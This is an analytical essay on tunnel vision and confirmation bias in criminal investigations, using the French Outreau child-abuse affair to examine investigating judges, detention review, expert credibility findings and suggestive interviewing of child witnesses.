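# Tunnel vision in single-investigator systems and the Outreau affair

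## What tunnel vision is, and what a French investigating judge does

The Outreau affair was a French child-abuse case in which courts acquitted thirteen of the seventeen defendants in 2004 and 2005. It began with real crimes against the children of one family in Outreau, a town in northern France. Some of the guilty adults and several children then accused others, and an investigating judge, Fabrice Burgaud, built a case on their accusations. According to Houillon's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (2006), the report of the parliamentary inquiry into the affair, twelve of the thirteen had spent a combined total of nearly 26 years in detention by the time a second court cleared the last six defendants, and another suspect had died in detention.

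Writers on wrongful convictions use the term "tunnel vision" for the failure in which an investigator settles on one theory of a case and interprets all later evidence in light of it. The idea is based on confirmation bias, an older concept from psychology.

### Confirmation bias

The Innocence Project (2017), an American organisation that works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, defines confirmation bias as selectively seeking, recalling, weighting or interpreting information in ways that support an existing belief. In selective search, people look for the evidence they would expect if their favoured idea were true and neglect the evidence they would expect if a rival idea were true. In biased interpretation, they count ambiguous facts as support and find objections to facts that don't fit. People may also keep a belief after learning that their first reason for it was false.

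It can be hard for people to notice that their own interpretation is biased. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Understanding Tunnel Vision* quotes a 2017 Alberta ruling on a sexual assault investigation. The lead detective had complained that the accused was still giving "false information to the community". Under questioning, he conceded that he was referring to witnesses' reports that the accused was telling people he was innocent.

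The best-known demonstration of selective search is a number puzzle. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these fitted a simple rule. To find the rule, each student wrote more sets of three numbers, giving a reason for each, and Wason said only whether the set fitted. Students were to announce a rule once they felt highly confident of it. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude", which is much looser than the example suggests.

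Suppose a student guesses that the rule is "numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24. The answer is yes both times, and it will be yes for every such set, because the actual rule is only that the numbers go up. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, since the guess predicts a no and the answer is yes. But the student has no reason to try that set unless the aim is to find out whether the guess is wrong.

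Only six of the 29 students announced the right rule on their first attempt. Another 22 first announced a wrong one, and one student announced nothing. The six tried an average of eight sets before announcing a rule, while the 22 tried fewer than four. The six also wrote down more sets that clashed with their own stated ideas than sets that agreed with them (a ratio of 1.79), while for the others agreeing sets outnumbered clashing ones by about four to one. In 18 of the 22 wrong cases, the reason the student gave for the first set became all or part of the announced rule.

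After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set of numbers they wrote still fitted that rule in just over half the cases. Three students later announced the same rule again in different words. One of them first proposed that the middle number is the mean of the outer two. When told this was wrong, the student proposed that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two. Both rules describe numbers that rise or fall in equal steps.

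Testing the cases one expects to succeed is often a good method, so none of this proves that the students wanted to be right. If the hidden rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who guessed "going up by two" and tried 7, 9, 11 would have been told no immediately. The method fails when the true rule is broader than the guess, because every example that fits the guess also fits the rule, and the tester cannot know beforehand whether this is the case.

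The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the suspect is guilty, divided by its probability if the suspect is innocent. Suppose a witness would report a car like the suspect's near the scene in 60 of 100 cases where the suspect is guilty, and in 20 of 100 where the suspect is innocent. The ratio is 60/20 = 3, so the report triples the odds of guilt, for example from 1:10 to 3:10.

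Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, however much of it there is. The set 8, 10, 12 was certain to get a yes under both the student's rule and Wason's, so its ratio was 1. The Alberta detective's evidence was no better, since an innocent man is at least as likely as a guilty one to protest his innocence. An investigator who asks only how well a fact fits the suspect's guilt can't work out the ratio, because it also depends on how well the fact fits his innocence.

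### Tunnel vision

The Public Prosecution Service of Canada, which conducts federal prosecutions, describes tunnel vision as a tendency of police, prosecutors and others to fix on one theory of a case and dismiss or underweight whatever contradicts it. It distinguishes this from confirmation bias, which most legal scholars treat as an element of tunnel vision. Tunnel vision narrows the investigation to a single target, while confirmation bias affects how investigators interpret the evidence about that target. A detective could therefore weigh every document in a file fairly and still have tunnel vision, if nobody had collected documents about anyone else. The Service adds hindsight bias as another factor, because once a theory exists, the outcome seems to have been predictable all along and an accused person's past conduct begins to look like a prelude to the crime.

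The most cited legal treatment of tunnel vision is *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases* (2006), by Findley and Scott of the University of Wisconsin. They start from more than 170 convictions that DNA tests had overturned in the previous fifteen years. They argue that tunnel vision was present in almost all of these cases and affected each of the familiar causes of the wrongful convictions, such as mistaken eyewitnesses, false confessions, bad forensic science and jailhouse informers. They call it a natural human tendency and trace it first to cognitive distortions that make it hard to stay open-minded in any setting. Institutional pressures, they say, worsen it by leading officials to pursue a particular suspect too soon or with too much zeal. They also write that the justice system's own policies and rules in some respects openly demand or teach tunnel vision.

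Their "almost every case" needs some care, because a wrongful conviction by definition means that somebody held on to a false theory to the end, and anyone who looks back through the file will find the moment when attention narrowed. Investigators presumably narrow their attention early in many correct convictions too, so a collection of exonerations cannot show how often doing so causes harm. The division of causes is more useful than the count. Better training or a better investigator might solve the problem if it lay only in the investigator's thinking, but if the post itself is part of the cause, the next person to hold it will face the same pressure.

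The Public Prosecution Service of Canada lists institutional factors in tunnel vision, including heavy caseloads, which push people towards mental shortcuts, and pressure from victims' families, the public, colleagues and supervisors. It also cites a Canadian study suggesting that investigators who regularly handle child and elder abuse are more tolerant of misconduct in what they take to be a good cause. The case file adds to the pressure on prosecutors because it typically contains extensive evidence against the accused and usually nothing about other suspects or facts that do not fit. Even an open-minded prosecutor receives only what an earlier investigator thought worth collecting. The Service doubts that education or conscious effort alone can prevent tunnel vision.

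### How a serious case moves through the French system

Most French prosecutions do not involve an investigating judge. The police investigate under a public prosecutor, who sends the suspect directly to a trial court. In 2025 prosecutors referred 34,989 of 664,768 prosecuted suspects, or about 5.3 per cent, to an investigating judge, according to provisional figures in the Ministère de la Justice's *Le traitement des mis en cause par les parquets* (2026). The share was under 5 per cent when the Outreau inquiry reported in 2006, but the two figures do not establish a rise, because counting suspects gives a different share from counting cases.

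The small share includes the most serious cases. The Ministère de la Justice's *Le juge d'instruction* (2026) explains that a judicial investigation is compulsory for a *crime* (the French legal class that covers murder and rape), optional for the middle class of offences, and exceptional for petty ones.

An investigating judge (*juge d'instruction*) can open a case only if the public prosecutor sends an opening request, the *réquisitoire*, or someone who claims to be a victim files a complaint and joins the proceedings as a civil party, with rights of their own in the criminal case. Prosecutors initiated 72 per cent of the 16,350 investigations that began in 2025. Once a case is open, the judge directs the investigation, questions suspects and witnesses, delegates tasks to the police, and orders searches, telephone taps and expert reports. The judge can also hold a confrontation, in which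 accusers and accused answer questions in each other's presence.

The judge may place a person under formal investigation (*mise en examen*) if "serious or consistent" indications make their guilt plausible. This threshold is far short of proof, and the number of suspects can grow as the investigation goes on. Suspects with this status have the right to a lawyer and may submit observations and request particular inquiries, but they can also be detained and sent for trial. A person under weaker suspicion may be given the intermediate status of assisted witness. An assisted witness may have a lawyer with access to the file, and the judge cannot detain them or send them for trial.

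Since 2001, an investigating judge has needed another judge's approval to jail a suspect. A law of June 2000 gave that decision to the detention judge (*juge des libertés et de la détention*), a post it created to provide what French lawyers call a *double regard*, or second look. The investigating judge requests detention, and the detention judge either grants it or leaves the suspect free, under court supervision if necessary. The permitted grounds include the risk that suspects will pressure witnesses or coordinate their stories, the need to keep them available to the courts, and disturbance to public order. These grounds concern what would happen if the suspect went free much more than whether the accusation is true.

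Detention judges granted 92 per cent of investigating judges' requests in 2001 and 89.7 per cent in 2004, according to Houillon, who took the figures as proof that the second review had failed. They fall short of proof, because investigating judges may not make requests they expect a colleague to refuse. The approval rate could therefore be high even if detention judges were a real check.

The investigating chamber (*chambre de l'instruction*), a panel of the court of appeal, sits above both judges. A suspect can appeal to it against detention. The defence can also appeal when the investigating judge refuses to order an inquiry or a second expert opinion, although the chamber's president decides whether such an appeal reaches the full panel. At the time of Outreau, the chamber heard lawyers behind closed doors, and the law limited them to brief observations.

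When the investigation is complete, the investigating judge issues a closing order. This may be a *non-lieu*, which ends the case without a trial, or, for a serious crime, a committal to the assize court (*cour d'assises*), where professional judges and lay jurors hear the evidence in public. Some serious crimes now go instead to a departmental criminal court, which has no jury. Investigations that ended in such a committal in 2025 had lasted 33 months on average, and nearly half of the people committed were in detention at the time. At Outreau, the prosecutor's office received the case on 5 December 2000 and the committal order followed on 13 March 2003. The evidence was first tested in public at the trial in Saint-Omer, which ended in July 2004. Defendants convicted by an assize court can appeal to another one, which rehears the whole case. The last six Outreau defendants to be acquitted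 won their acquittals on such an appeal.

Throughout the investigation, the judge has a duty to investigate *à charge et à décharge*, for both guilt and innocence. An investigating judge who recently addressed an Assemblée nationale hearing described the office as independent and impartial, and called its holders "a rare species". A judge who hears of an alibi should pursue it as hard as an accusation, and the suspect depends on the judge to do so. The defence may ask for a witness interview or a medical test, but the decision belongs to the same judge who found the indications of guilt serious enough for a formal investigation.

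Critics told the 2006 inquiry that nobody can be both detective and impartial judge, and that investigating judges in practice look almost solely for guilt. Houillon replied that 8,294 of the 34,839 investigations closed in 2003 (about 24 per cent) had ended in a *non-lieu*, a dismissal without trial. This shows that an investigation doesn't have to lead to a trial, but it is much weaker evidence of how judges search, because they also issue a *non-lieu* when the offender remains unidentified or the time limit for prosecution has run out. The Ministère de la Justice's recent figures for individual suspects leave out cases with no identified offender. They show that 27 per cent of suspects whose investigations closed in 2025 left without a trial. Even so, a dismissal may come from a judge who looked for evidence of innocence or from one who looked only for guilt and did not find enough.

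In two-party systems such as those of England, Canada and the United States, police and prosecutors build one case and the defence can build another. Each side questions the other's witnesses, and the judge who presides has gathered none of the evidence. The defence lawyer has no duty to be balanced, and has both the role and the incentive to defeat the prosecution's case. This kind of testing is called adversarial challenge. The difference from France is one of degree, since Canadian prosecutors also have a duty to seek justice and not merely convictions, and French defence lawyers fight hard at trial. But during the two or three years before a French trial, the defence lawyer works mainly by petitioning the judge whose theory is in question. A lawyer in a two-party system can look for another suspect without asking permission, if someone pays for the search. Houillon thought the poorest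 defendants would seldom be able to pay.

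## Child witnesses and court psychologists at Outreau

Police searched for evidence that a supposed network in Outreau had filmed children, but found no camera, tapes or photographs. The case against the thirteen people later acquitted therefore depended on what children and a few adults said, and on psychologists who told Burgaud, the investigating judge, that these accusers were credible.

### How the children's words reached the file

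Four brothers, whose parents were among the guilty, were living with foster carers when they began to accuse people outside the family. The 2006 Assemblée nationale inquiry, whose report Houillon wrote, traced how their accusations reached the prosecutor. A carer noted what a child said and told a social worker, who wrote it up. The head of the local child welfare office then informed the prosecutor. None of the write-ups recorded whether the child had spoken unprompted or in answer to a question.

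A note of 7 June 2001 describes how one allegation against a doctor developed. A boy mentioned a "doctor", and when his carer asked what the doctor did, the boy said the doctor treated him. She pressed him a little, and he described abuse. She then telephoned his brother's carer, and the brother "remembered" a doctor too and gave a name. A third carer, who lived opposite the second, added that the girl in her charge was afraid of her family doctor, who had the same surname.

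Three children's reports seem to implicate the same man. If the reports were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, together they would multiply the odds of guilt by 27. If the second and third only repeated the first, the three together would multiply the odds by at most 3.

The carers also filled gaps in the children's accounts. One boy wrote down a garbled surname and said he didn't know the first name. The carers' version had a recognisable surname, a first name, the location of the couple's house and the husband's profession. On 15 June 2001 a carer sent in a list of fifteen names with the boy's comment beside each. In December the boy gave Burgaud 27 names, and the carer, who was in the room, remarked that he had told her of about forty. The inquiry concluded that this sorting and completing had trained the child to answer police and judges.

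She told police she had been careful. She had set traps for the boy, and her son had once offered him two desserts if he would say he had lied. The boy refused. His refusal suggests that he wasn't making accusations for small treats, but a child who had come to believe a false story might refuse too.

The children had many chances to compare accounts. Several lived in the same small town and went to the same schools. Police summoned the most frequent accusers at the same time, so they waited together. During one wait, a boy accused a man who had just walked out of an office in the police station. A few days later he said he had recognised three men there. His brother accused someone in a sports shop.

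These many accusations were a chance to find out how readily the boys would accuse a stranger. The prosecutor, the investigating judge and the investigating chamber mentioned none of them in the documents that sent the suspects to trial.

The inquiry did not put most of the blame on the carers. They had been told to write down the children's spontaneous remarks and ask no questions, but the head of their service admitted that their training was "a bit quick". Their job was to give frightened children a home, not to doubt them. The inquiry found no record of a police officer or judge asking how the carers were getting so much information.

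### A hundred interviews, seven recordings

On 6 March 2001 police arrested six people whom the brothers had accused and interviewed sixteen children, some of whom had seen their parents' arrest that morning. The interviews began at 7.25 with a girl of four. Captain Didier Wallet, the only member of the local juvenile squad trained to interview children, conducted ten of the interviews. By July 2002, 44 children had given about a hundred interviews. Two of the brothers had given seven each, and they also had to answer psychologists' questions.

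Their stories changed over those months. Their accounts of being taken to Belgium and abused there became definite only in the summer of 2001. They spoke of the killing of a little girl only after an adult suspect had invented it in January 2002. Other children flatly denied what the accusers said about them, and the inquiry found no sign that these denials made anyone more critical.

One of the first people accused was a man with a severe physical disability. Wallet told the man's mother that her son obviously could not have done what the child described, so it must have been someone else. She later told the inquiry that he should have added that the child might have been talking nonsense. Wallet took the disability as evidence that the child had named the wrong person, but he still accepted the rest of the child's story.

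Burgaud questioned some of the children himself, much as he questioned adults. He opened several interviews by reminding the child of an earlier statement and asking to go over it again. A defence lawyer told the inquiry that this made it hard for the child to retract the statement. She cited the psychiatrist Paul Bensussan, who thought that asking "What happened?" would have been enough. An open question also tests whether the child gives the same account without prompting.

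Recordings would have let others judge the questions police asked the children. A 1998 law required police to film interviews with child victims of sexual offences unless the child refused, but they filmed only seven of the hundred or so interviews at Outreau. Officers usually wrote in the record that the child had declined. The inquiry suspected that officers who lacked proper equipment had strongly suggested that the children refuse.

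Figures in the Ministère de la justice's *Rapport du groupe de travail chargé de tirer les enseignements du traitement* (2005), written by a panel of judges, police, lawyers and experts, support the suspicion. In one département near Paris, 328 of the 336 children whom police interviewed about sexual violence in 2003 had supposedly refused, while in some other units more than 80 per cent agreed. Children's willingness is unlikely to vary so much between police stations.

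Burgaud recorded none of his own interviews with children. His written reason was that the abusers had filmed the children, so another camera would add to their trauma, and he twice cited psychologists' findings of severe trauma in support. The concern was reasonable in itself, and the ministry's panel listed such filming among the grounds for refusal that deserve particular weight. But Burgaud was treating as established something he was supposed to be investigating. (French rules now accept only a technical fault as an excuse for not recording, according to the Assemblée nationale record of written questions.)

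### What the judge asked the experts

Psychiatrists and psychologists wrote 84 reports in the case. In 2001 Burgaud assigned one psychologist, Marie-Christine Gryson-Dejehansart, to examine all sixteen children who were old enough, and another, Michel Emirzé, to examine all eighteen suspects. Psychiatrists also examined the suspects. Some of the questions for the experts were routine, such as whether a suspect was mentally ill. Others were asked on the assumption that psychology could answer them.

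Burgaud asked whether each suspect had the character traits of "sexual abusers". The psychiatrists found such traits in none of the eighteen. Emirzé found some in most of them (the inquiry's report implies fourteen in one passage and gives ten in another). He worked from a list of thirteen traits that included emotional immaturity, self-centredness and an undercurrent of aggression, and two were enough for a match. He told the inquiry in 2006 that no typical abuser personality exists and that he now answered the question differently.

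Even the psychiatrists hedged about one suspect, a priest, writing that his failure to admit the acts called for caution. Like the Alberta detective, they treated a denial as a possible sign of guilt.

The inquiry thought that putting the same questions to psychiatrists and psychologists created an illusion of debate. The two professions had different training and methods, each had to reinterpret the questions to make sense of them, and nobody made them resolve their disagreements. The prosecutor, the investigating judge and the investigating chamber could then choose which findings to use. For three suspects, these officials quoted the psychologist's finding in their final documents and left out the psychiatrists' opposite one.

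In the question that mattered most, Burgaud asked Gryson-Dejehansart to state the "degree of credibility" of each child's declarations, and she found all sixteen credible. She looked for signs that the child was reliving a scene, which she believed a child who was making things up could not show. She also applied Statement Validity Assessment, in which an examiner checks an account for features such as coherence, incidental detail and descriptions of acts the child does not understand.

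The central part of that method has some value. Vrij (2005), in *Criteria-Based Content Analysis*, reviewed 37 studies and put its error rate in laboratory work at about 30 per cent. If it passes 70 per cent of true accounts and 30 per cent of false ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which would raise the probability that an account is true from 50 per cent to roughly 70 per cent. That is well short of the "entire credibility" that appears in the committal documents.

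The bigger problem at Outreau was that the method doesn't test whether a child has named the right people. Several of these children had really suffered abuse, so they could describe it vividly and accurately. A child could have met every criterion and still have been wrong about who else was present.

By February 2002 the invented killing had made the case look doubtful, and Burgaud ordered new examinations of the four brothers and four adult accusers. He asked Gryson-Dejehansart to suggest a colleague for the children's examinations, and she proposed a professor, Jean-Luc Viaux. Emirzé likewise recommended the man who joined him in examining the adults.

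A second examiner is useful if he is likely to notice what the first one missed. If the first examiner picks the second, the two may well share the same assumptions and so make mistakes on the same cases. Both pairs of examiners reported full agreement. Viaux later told the inquiry that he and Gryson-Dejehansart had used different methods and differed over wording, but had not reported this because they agreed on the substance. French law required experts to report such differences.

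Emirzé and his colleague saw all four adults in one day, in several towns, and wrote about half a page of analysis on each. They declared the children's mother, the main adult accuser, credible.

The wording of the new questions also favoured some answers. Burgaud did ask whether the accusers might have invented things. But two men had withdrawn accusations, and he asked whether pressure or threats could explain one man's reversals and whether the other had changed his account out of attachment to his father. In both cases he suggested a reason to discount the retraction without raising the possibility that it was true.

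The experts were asked whether their findings about the brothers weakened or strengthened the children's credibility. Viaux considered this question absurd and says he did not answer it. The joint report instead used the word "validity" for the testimony, without explaining the change, and the judges took this to mean that the brothers were credible.

Two psychologists expressed doubts, but their opinions did not change the investigation. One sat in on police interviews with a girl, called her credible in February 2002, and three weeks later found that she mainly wanted the officer's attention. The other, working on a different case, doubted a child's accusations against the priest.

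### Second opinions and the end of "credibility"

Defence lawyers repeatedly asked for new examinations. Burgaud turned down every request except four that concerned reports already under way, and the investigating chamber rejected every appeal it heard.

Some of the requests failed because of their timing. Burgaud gave the parties ten days to respond to a report, though he had held some reports for almost a year before sending them out. One woman received the psychologist's report on 25 March 2002, and the psychiatrists' report, which contradicted it, was added to the file several weeks later. Her lawyer pointed out the contradiction and asked for a new examination, but Burgaud ruled that the request was too late. The lawyer had also proposed the psychologist who had doubted the girl, and Burgaud replied that suspects could not choose their experts.

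Other refusals were circular. When a suspect complained that she had been examined in poor conditions, Burgaud answered that the expert had not noticed this. When a mother objected that Gryson-Dejehansart had presented the father to the child as the abuser, Burgaud saw no reason to doubt the objectivity of the expert he had appointed.

Gryson-Dejehansart's impartiality was open to question because she was president of an association that cared for child victims after trials and received money from the département, a civil party in the case. She said that the subsidy covered only volunteers' expenses and that local magistrates knew of the association. The first trial court replaced her.

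In June 2002 the investigating chamber wrote that a statement could be a lie however credible it was. But four months later, when a suspect asked for his family's doctors to testify about his child's credibility, the chamber refused because the psychologist had already found the child credible.

According to the justice ministry's panel, a "credible" complainant in forensic medicine was one without delusions, pathological lying, intellectual disability or a similar condition. Such a person could still lie, or say something false out of loyalty to a relative, but judges gradually took the word to mean "truthful". The panel recommended removing the word from all expert assignments, and a circular of May 2005 told judges to stop using it. Bensussan showed the inquiry an assignment from March 2006 in which a judge still asked him whether someone was credible.

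The panel proposed six questions for the expert instead, including one on how the disclosure came about and what might have influenced it. At Outreau no expert had considered what the children might have picked up from one another, from television or from the horror and pornographic films in the brothers' home.

### Experiments on suggestion

Psychologists had been studying such influences for years before the Outreau investigation. *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports* (Leichtman and Ceci, 1995) describes an experiment in which a stranger called Sam Stone made a harmless two-minute visit to nursery classes, with 176 children aged three to six taking part. One group heard stories beforehand about how clumsy he was. Another was interviewed four times over the ten weeks after the visit, with leading questions about a torn book and a dirty teddy bear. A third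 group had both the stories and the leading questions, and a control group had neither. A new interviewer then asked all the children what had happened.

Among the three- and four-year-olds who had heard the stories and the leading questions, 46 per cent blamed Sam Stone without prompting, and 72 per cent did so when asked about the book or the bear. About 44 per cent said they had seen him do it, and 21 per cent still said so when the interviewer gently expressed doubt. In the control group, only about a tenth of the youngest children blamed him even when asked directly. Professionals who watched videotapes of some of the children could not tell the accurate accounts from the false ones.

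In *More Than Suggestion*, Garven, Wood, Malpass and colleagues (1998) tested interview techniques from the McMartin case, a Californian nursery school prosecution of the 1980s that ended without a conviction. A man read a story to 66 children of similar ages. A week later, interviewers questioned each child for about five minutes. They asked some of the children misleading questions about the man. With the others, they also cited what other children had supposedly said, praised accusations and showed disappointment at denials. The first group agreed with 17 per cent of the false claims and the second with 58 per cent.

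Rumours can have similar effects without any interviewer. In *Believing Is Seeing* (2006), Principe, Kanaya, Ceci and colleagues let some preschoolers overhear adults saying that a magician's rabbit had escaped in their school. A week later, these children, and classmates who had heard the rumour from them, reported the loose rabbit about as often as children who had really seen one. Many said they had seen it themselves.

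The experiments undermine the idea that an account must be true if a child volunteers it, adds details and sticks to it. They don't give a rate of false accusation for Outreau, because several of the children there were older, and older children resist suggestion better. Researchers also cannot ethically try to implant memories of abuse.

They also led to a better way of interviewing, the protocol of the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD), an American research agency. The interviewer first tells the child that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. The child then practises describing a neutral event. Next, the interviewer asks about the allegation with open invitations such as "Tell me everything that happened", follows up in the child's own words, and leaves specific questions until late in the interview.

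*A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness of investigative interviews with children* (Lamb, Orbach, Hershkowitz and colleagues, 2007) reviews studies of real investigations in several countries. Interviewers who followed the protocol used at least three times as many open-ended prompts as before and about half as many suggestive or multiple-choice questions.

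The protocol does not seem to protect suspects at the expense of victims. *Do Case Outcomes Change When Investigative Interviewing Practices Change?* (Pipe, Orbach, Lamb and colleagues, 2013) compared 1,280 American cases from before and after the protocol was introduced. Prosecutors filed charges more often afterwards, and the few cases that went to trial ended in conviction more often. The comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in the same years.

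Even when children are interviewed well, someone still has to judge whether their accounts are credible, as Burgaud asked his experts to do. In *Improving Credibility Assessment in Child Sexual Abuse Allegations* (Hershkowitz, Fisher, Lamb and colleagues, 2007), 42 experienced Israeli investigators judged transcripts of 24 interviews for which independent evidence existed. They were more accurate when the interviewer had used the protocol, but they still had trouble recognising accounts of events that had probably not happened.

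### The children who were victims, and the Angers case

French courts recognised twelve of the Outreau children as victims. Gryson-Dejehansart put that number in the subtitle of *Outreau, la vérité abusée* (2009), in which she defends her work. Her defence has merit, because children she had called credible had suffered abuse, but the courts cleared a large share of the people accused of abusing them.

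Deliberate invention also appears to be uncommon. Trocmé and Bala (2005), in *False Allegations of Abuse and Neglect When Parents Separate*, found that caseworkers in a national sample of Canadian child protection investigations judged about 4 per cent of reports to be intentionally false. This figure leaves out sincere mistakes, including those that suggestion produces.

Some people who work with children think the acquittals did lasting damage. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Parole d'enfants, l'ère du doute* quotes a former president of a children's court as saying that people had come to see listening to a child as dangerous. In *Question écrite n° 20300*, addressed to the justice minister, the deputy Bocquet complained that the court at the first trial had seated the child victims in the dock. The argument continues in an Assemblée nationale inquiry into the courts' handling of incest, which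 has called Outreau relevant to its work and heard Bensussan on 6 May 2026 (*Compte rendu n° 34*, 2026).

French courts of the same period could convict on a large scale. In July 2005 an assize court in Angers, in western France, found 62 of 65 defendants guilty in a case with 45 child victims. JURIST's *French appeals court acquits one in landmark paedophilia case* (2007) reports that twelve of those convicted appealed and one was acquitted.

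In *French justice vindicated in abuse trial* (Wilson, 2005), a magistrate at the Angers court explained how the abuse case there differed from Outreau. He said the Angers investigators had identified the perpetrators before the victims and had built the main charges on confessions. That inquiry had begun with men who already had convictions for sexual offences. At Outreau, the names came mostly from the children and then from adults who confirmed them.

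Confessions are only a partial answer, however. At Outreau, some adults confessed to their own crimes and then falsely accused others. A confession is much stronger evidence against the person who makes it than against anyone else that person names.

The use of recordings is the better-documented difference between the Angers and Outreau cases. The Angers investigating judge filmed every interview with a child. The trial court there watched 21 of the 43 police recordings and 38 of the 40 from the judicial investigation, about forty hours in all. The first Outreau court watched two recordings made during the investigation, and the appeal court watched one.

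Recordings let the Angers jurors hear what an adult had asked before a child gave a name, which nobody could do for more than ninety of the Outreau interviews. This doesn't prove that recording produced the right verdicts at Angers. If most of the accusations there were true from the start, careless interviews might also have led to mostly correct convictions.

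## Why the reviewing judges did not stop the case, and how the trials undid it

Burgaud told the Assemblée nationale inquiry in February 2006 that nobody had told him at the time that he was on the wrong track. The prosecutor hadn't, he said, and neither had the chief prosecutor at the court of appeal or the investigating chamber. Deputies who called for the inquiry, in a proposal published by the Assemblée nationale, put the number of magistrates who took part in the case at more than fifty. (In France the term covers both judges and prosecutors.)

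### The warnings Burgaud received

Several people had objected, mostly to the way Burgaud ran confrontations. He sat suspects opposite three adults who had confessed and were accusing others. They were Myriam Badaoui, the mother of the four brothers, and a couple from the neighbourhood, Aurélie Grenon and David Delplanque. Badaoui always spoke first, then Grenon, then Delplanque. One defence lawyer complained that the other two went along with whatever Badaoui said. If he was right, the three accusations together were little stronger as evidence than Badaoui's alone.

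Delplanque's own lawyer and a colleague went to see Burgaud one evening and suggested questioning the three separately, with more open questions. He answered that the idea was "not stupid" but that he did not share it. Maurice Marlière, who made most of the detention decisions and had once been an investigating judge himself, also told Burgaud that he disagreed with the method, but Burgaud continued the group confrontations.

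François-Xavier Masson, who led the police team, soon thought that if they kept listening to Badaoui, half of Outreau would stand accused and the other half would be victims. He said his officers had stressed the risk of arresting everyone she and the children named. According to a Belgian police report added to the file in March 2002, a French detective had told the Belgians that after so many interviews the children were starting to invent things, and that Badaoui said yes to whatever anyone put to her.

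So Burgaud's statement is wrong as it stands, though the objections did not go as far as claiming that the suspects were innocent. Marlière criticised one method and kept ordering detention. He also pointed out that he had no legal power to supervise an investigating judge. The people who did have some power over the investigation agreed with Burgaud. Gérald Lesigne, the prosecutor, never appealed against any of Burgaud's orders during the investigation and never asked for an additional inquiry. In June 2001 Lesigne wrote to his superiors that the adults were making child pornography for sale. He called this established, although the file contained no evidence of it.

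Burgaud was in his first post, straight from the school for judges. In the spring of 2002 the president of his court and the president of the investigating chamber each raised the idea of adding a second investigating judge. He declined and told the chamber's president that he already had regular discussions with the prosecutor's office. The inquiry remarked that Burgaud's and the prosecutor's views of the case were too similar for these discussions to count as a second opinion.

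### The detention judges

The law set no minimum time for detention judges to read a file before jailing someone. Marlière usually received suspects at the end of the day, after the police and Burgaud had finished with them. Several times he got home at one or two in the morning, with hearings on detained migrants due to start at nine. His colleague Jocelyne Rubantel described deciding at one in the morning, when neither she nor the suspect had eaten and everyone in the room wanted to get it over with. Suspects could ask for a few days to prepare a defence, but they had to spend those days in prison, and apparently none of the Outreau suspects asked.

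The written records of these hearings are four or five lines each. Marlière believed that the law barred him from discussing the facts with the suspect. When the inquiry's president asked which article contained this rule, he conceded that it was his own reading and perhaps too restrictive. The article requires the judge to decide in light of the file's contents, and a detention judge from another court testified that some of her colleagues did examine the evidence. Lesigne read the law as Marlière did, so a suspect who wanted to explain why the accusation was false was speaking to two officials who thought they could not discuss it.

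If a detainee later applied for release, the judge had three working days to decide from a paper file and could not summon the detainee. Rubantel said she first saw the accused on television, during the trial.

These judges weighed the risks of release but did not examine the accusation, so a denial could count against the suspect. Their orders repeatedly cited his "system of defence", meaning his claim of innocence, and the heavy sentence he faced as signs that he might flee. Grenon, who had confessed to very serious acts, faced the same sentence, but a detention judge released her in August 2001 against Burgaud's advice, and the investigating chamber upheld the release when the prosecutor appealed. Daniel Legrand, an innocent young man of about her age who had denied everything, saw that she had confessed and been released. He later said that this was one reason he invented the story of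 the murdered girl.

Grenon's release also shows that the reviewers could overrule Burgaud. Marlière did so again in May 2002, when he freed another suspect after reading a brief of about twenty pages from the man's lawyer. He rarely received such briefs. One woman had no lawyer with her when a judge first jailed her, and none at either hearing to extend her detention.

Rubantel answered the charge that detention judges merely follow requests by saying that prosecutors and investigating judges had already sifted the cases. The inquiry itself conceded that the national approval rate of 92 per cent might only mean that the requests were justified.

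Outreau provides a small sample of how often judges granted unsound requests, which is the rate that matters. Burgaud asked for the detention of all thirteen people whom the courts later acquitted, and detention judges agreed in twelve cases, again 92 per cent. If judges approve detention as readily for innocent suspects as for suspects in general, their approval has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence of guilt. At Outreau the detention judges' review added very little, though thirteen linked decisions cannot establish that the same was true across the country.

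The detention judge refused only one initial detention request. It concerned a woman whose detention a deputy prosecutor had already opposed, and the inquiry found no other disagreement between the prosecutor's office and Burgaud during the investigation.

The detainees made probably 323 requests for release. The inquiry's report gives a total of 363, but it also counts 158 requests before the committal order and 165 after it, which add up to 323. A note in the report also gives 323, and the report describes the 165 as more than half of the total, which is true only of the lower figure. The priest Dominique Wiel made 129 requests, none of them successful, while another detainee made only one in 21 months.

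### The investigating chamber

Appeals went to the investigating chamber at Douai. Didier Beauvais, its president, said that he and four colleagues, one of whom worked half-time elsewhere, issued more than 2,600 rulings a year. They sat three times a week and heard about 25 cases each time. Before a sitting, each judge had two or three days at best to read about eight files and write reports on them. When a bailiff and his wife appealed against their detention, the file ran to seven or eight volumes and reached Beauvais about 48 hours before the hearing. The wife's lawyer also needed it, so Beauvais and the lawyer swapped volumes in a shared office.

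The justice ministry had no national figures on how often such chambers upheld the decisions they reviewed, so the inquiry examined the chamber's rulings on the detention of seven Outreau suspects between May 2001 and April 2003. The chamber upheld 60 of the 67 decisions. The seven included Badaoui, so not all of them were innocent.

The judges defended their work. One said that the chamber had never treated an earlier ruling as settled and that the institution had functioned well. Another, Sylvie Karas, said she read a colleague's previous ruling and looked up the passages in the file that it relied on. If she agreed with the analysis, she asked, "why go further?" That was a reasonable question for someone with eight files to read, but checking the cited passages only lets a judge see whether her colleague read them correctly, not what he left out.

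Much also depended on which judges were sitting. In April 2002 the chamber refused to release a woman who sold bread in the neighbourhood, without checking whether her brother could take her in. Four months later a differently composed panel freed her on condition that she live with him.

The chamber was no more active in reviewing how Burgaud investigated. Defence lawyers appealed about ten times against his refusals to carry out further inquiries, and the president kept six of these appeals from the full panel, three of them for reasons other than admissibility. Another appeal came from Thierry Dausque, who asked for a new confrontation after facing Badaoui, Grenon, Delplanque and their lawyers without a lawyer of his own. The chamber replied in October 2002 that he had been perfectly able to answer the accusations. He spent 39 months in detention, longer than anyone else who was acquitted.

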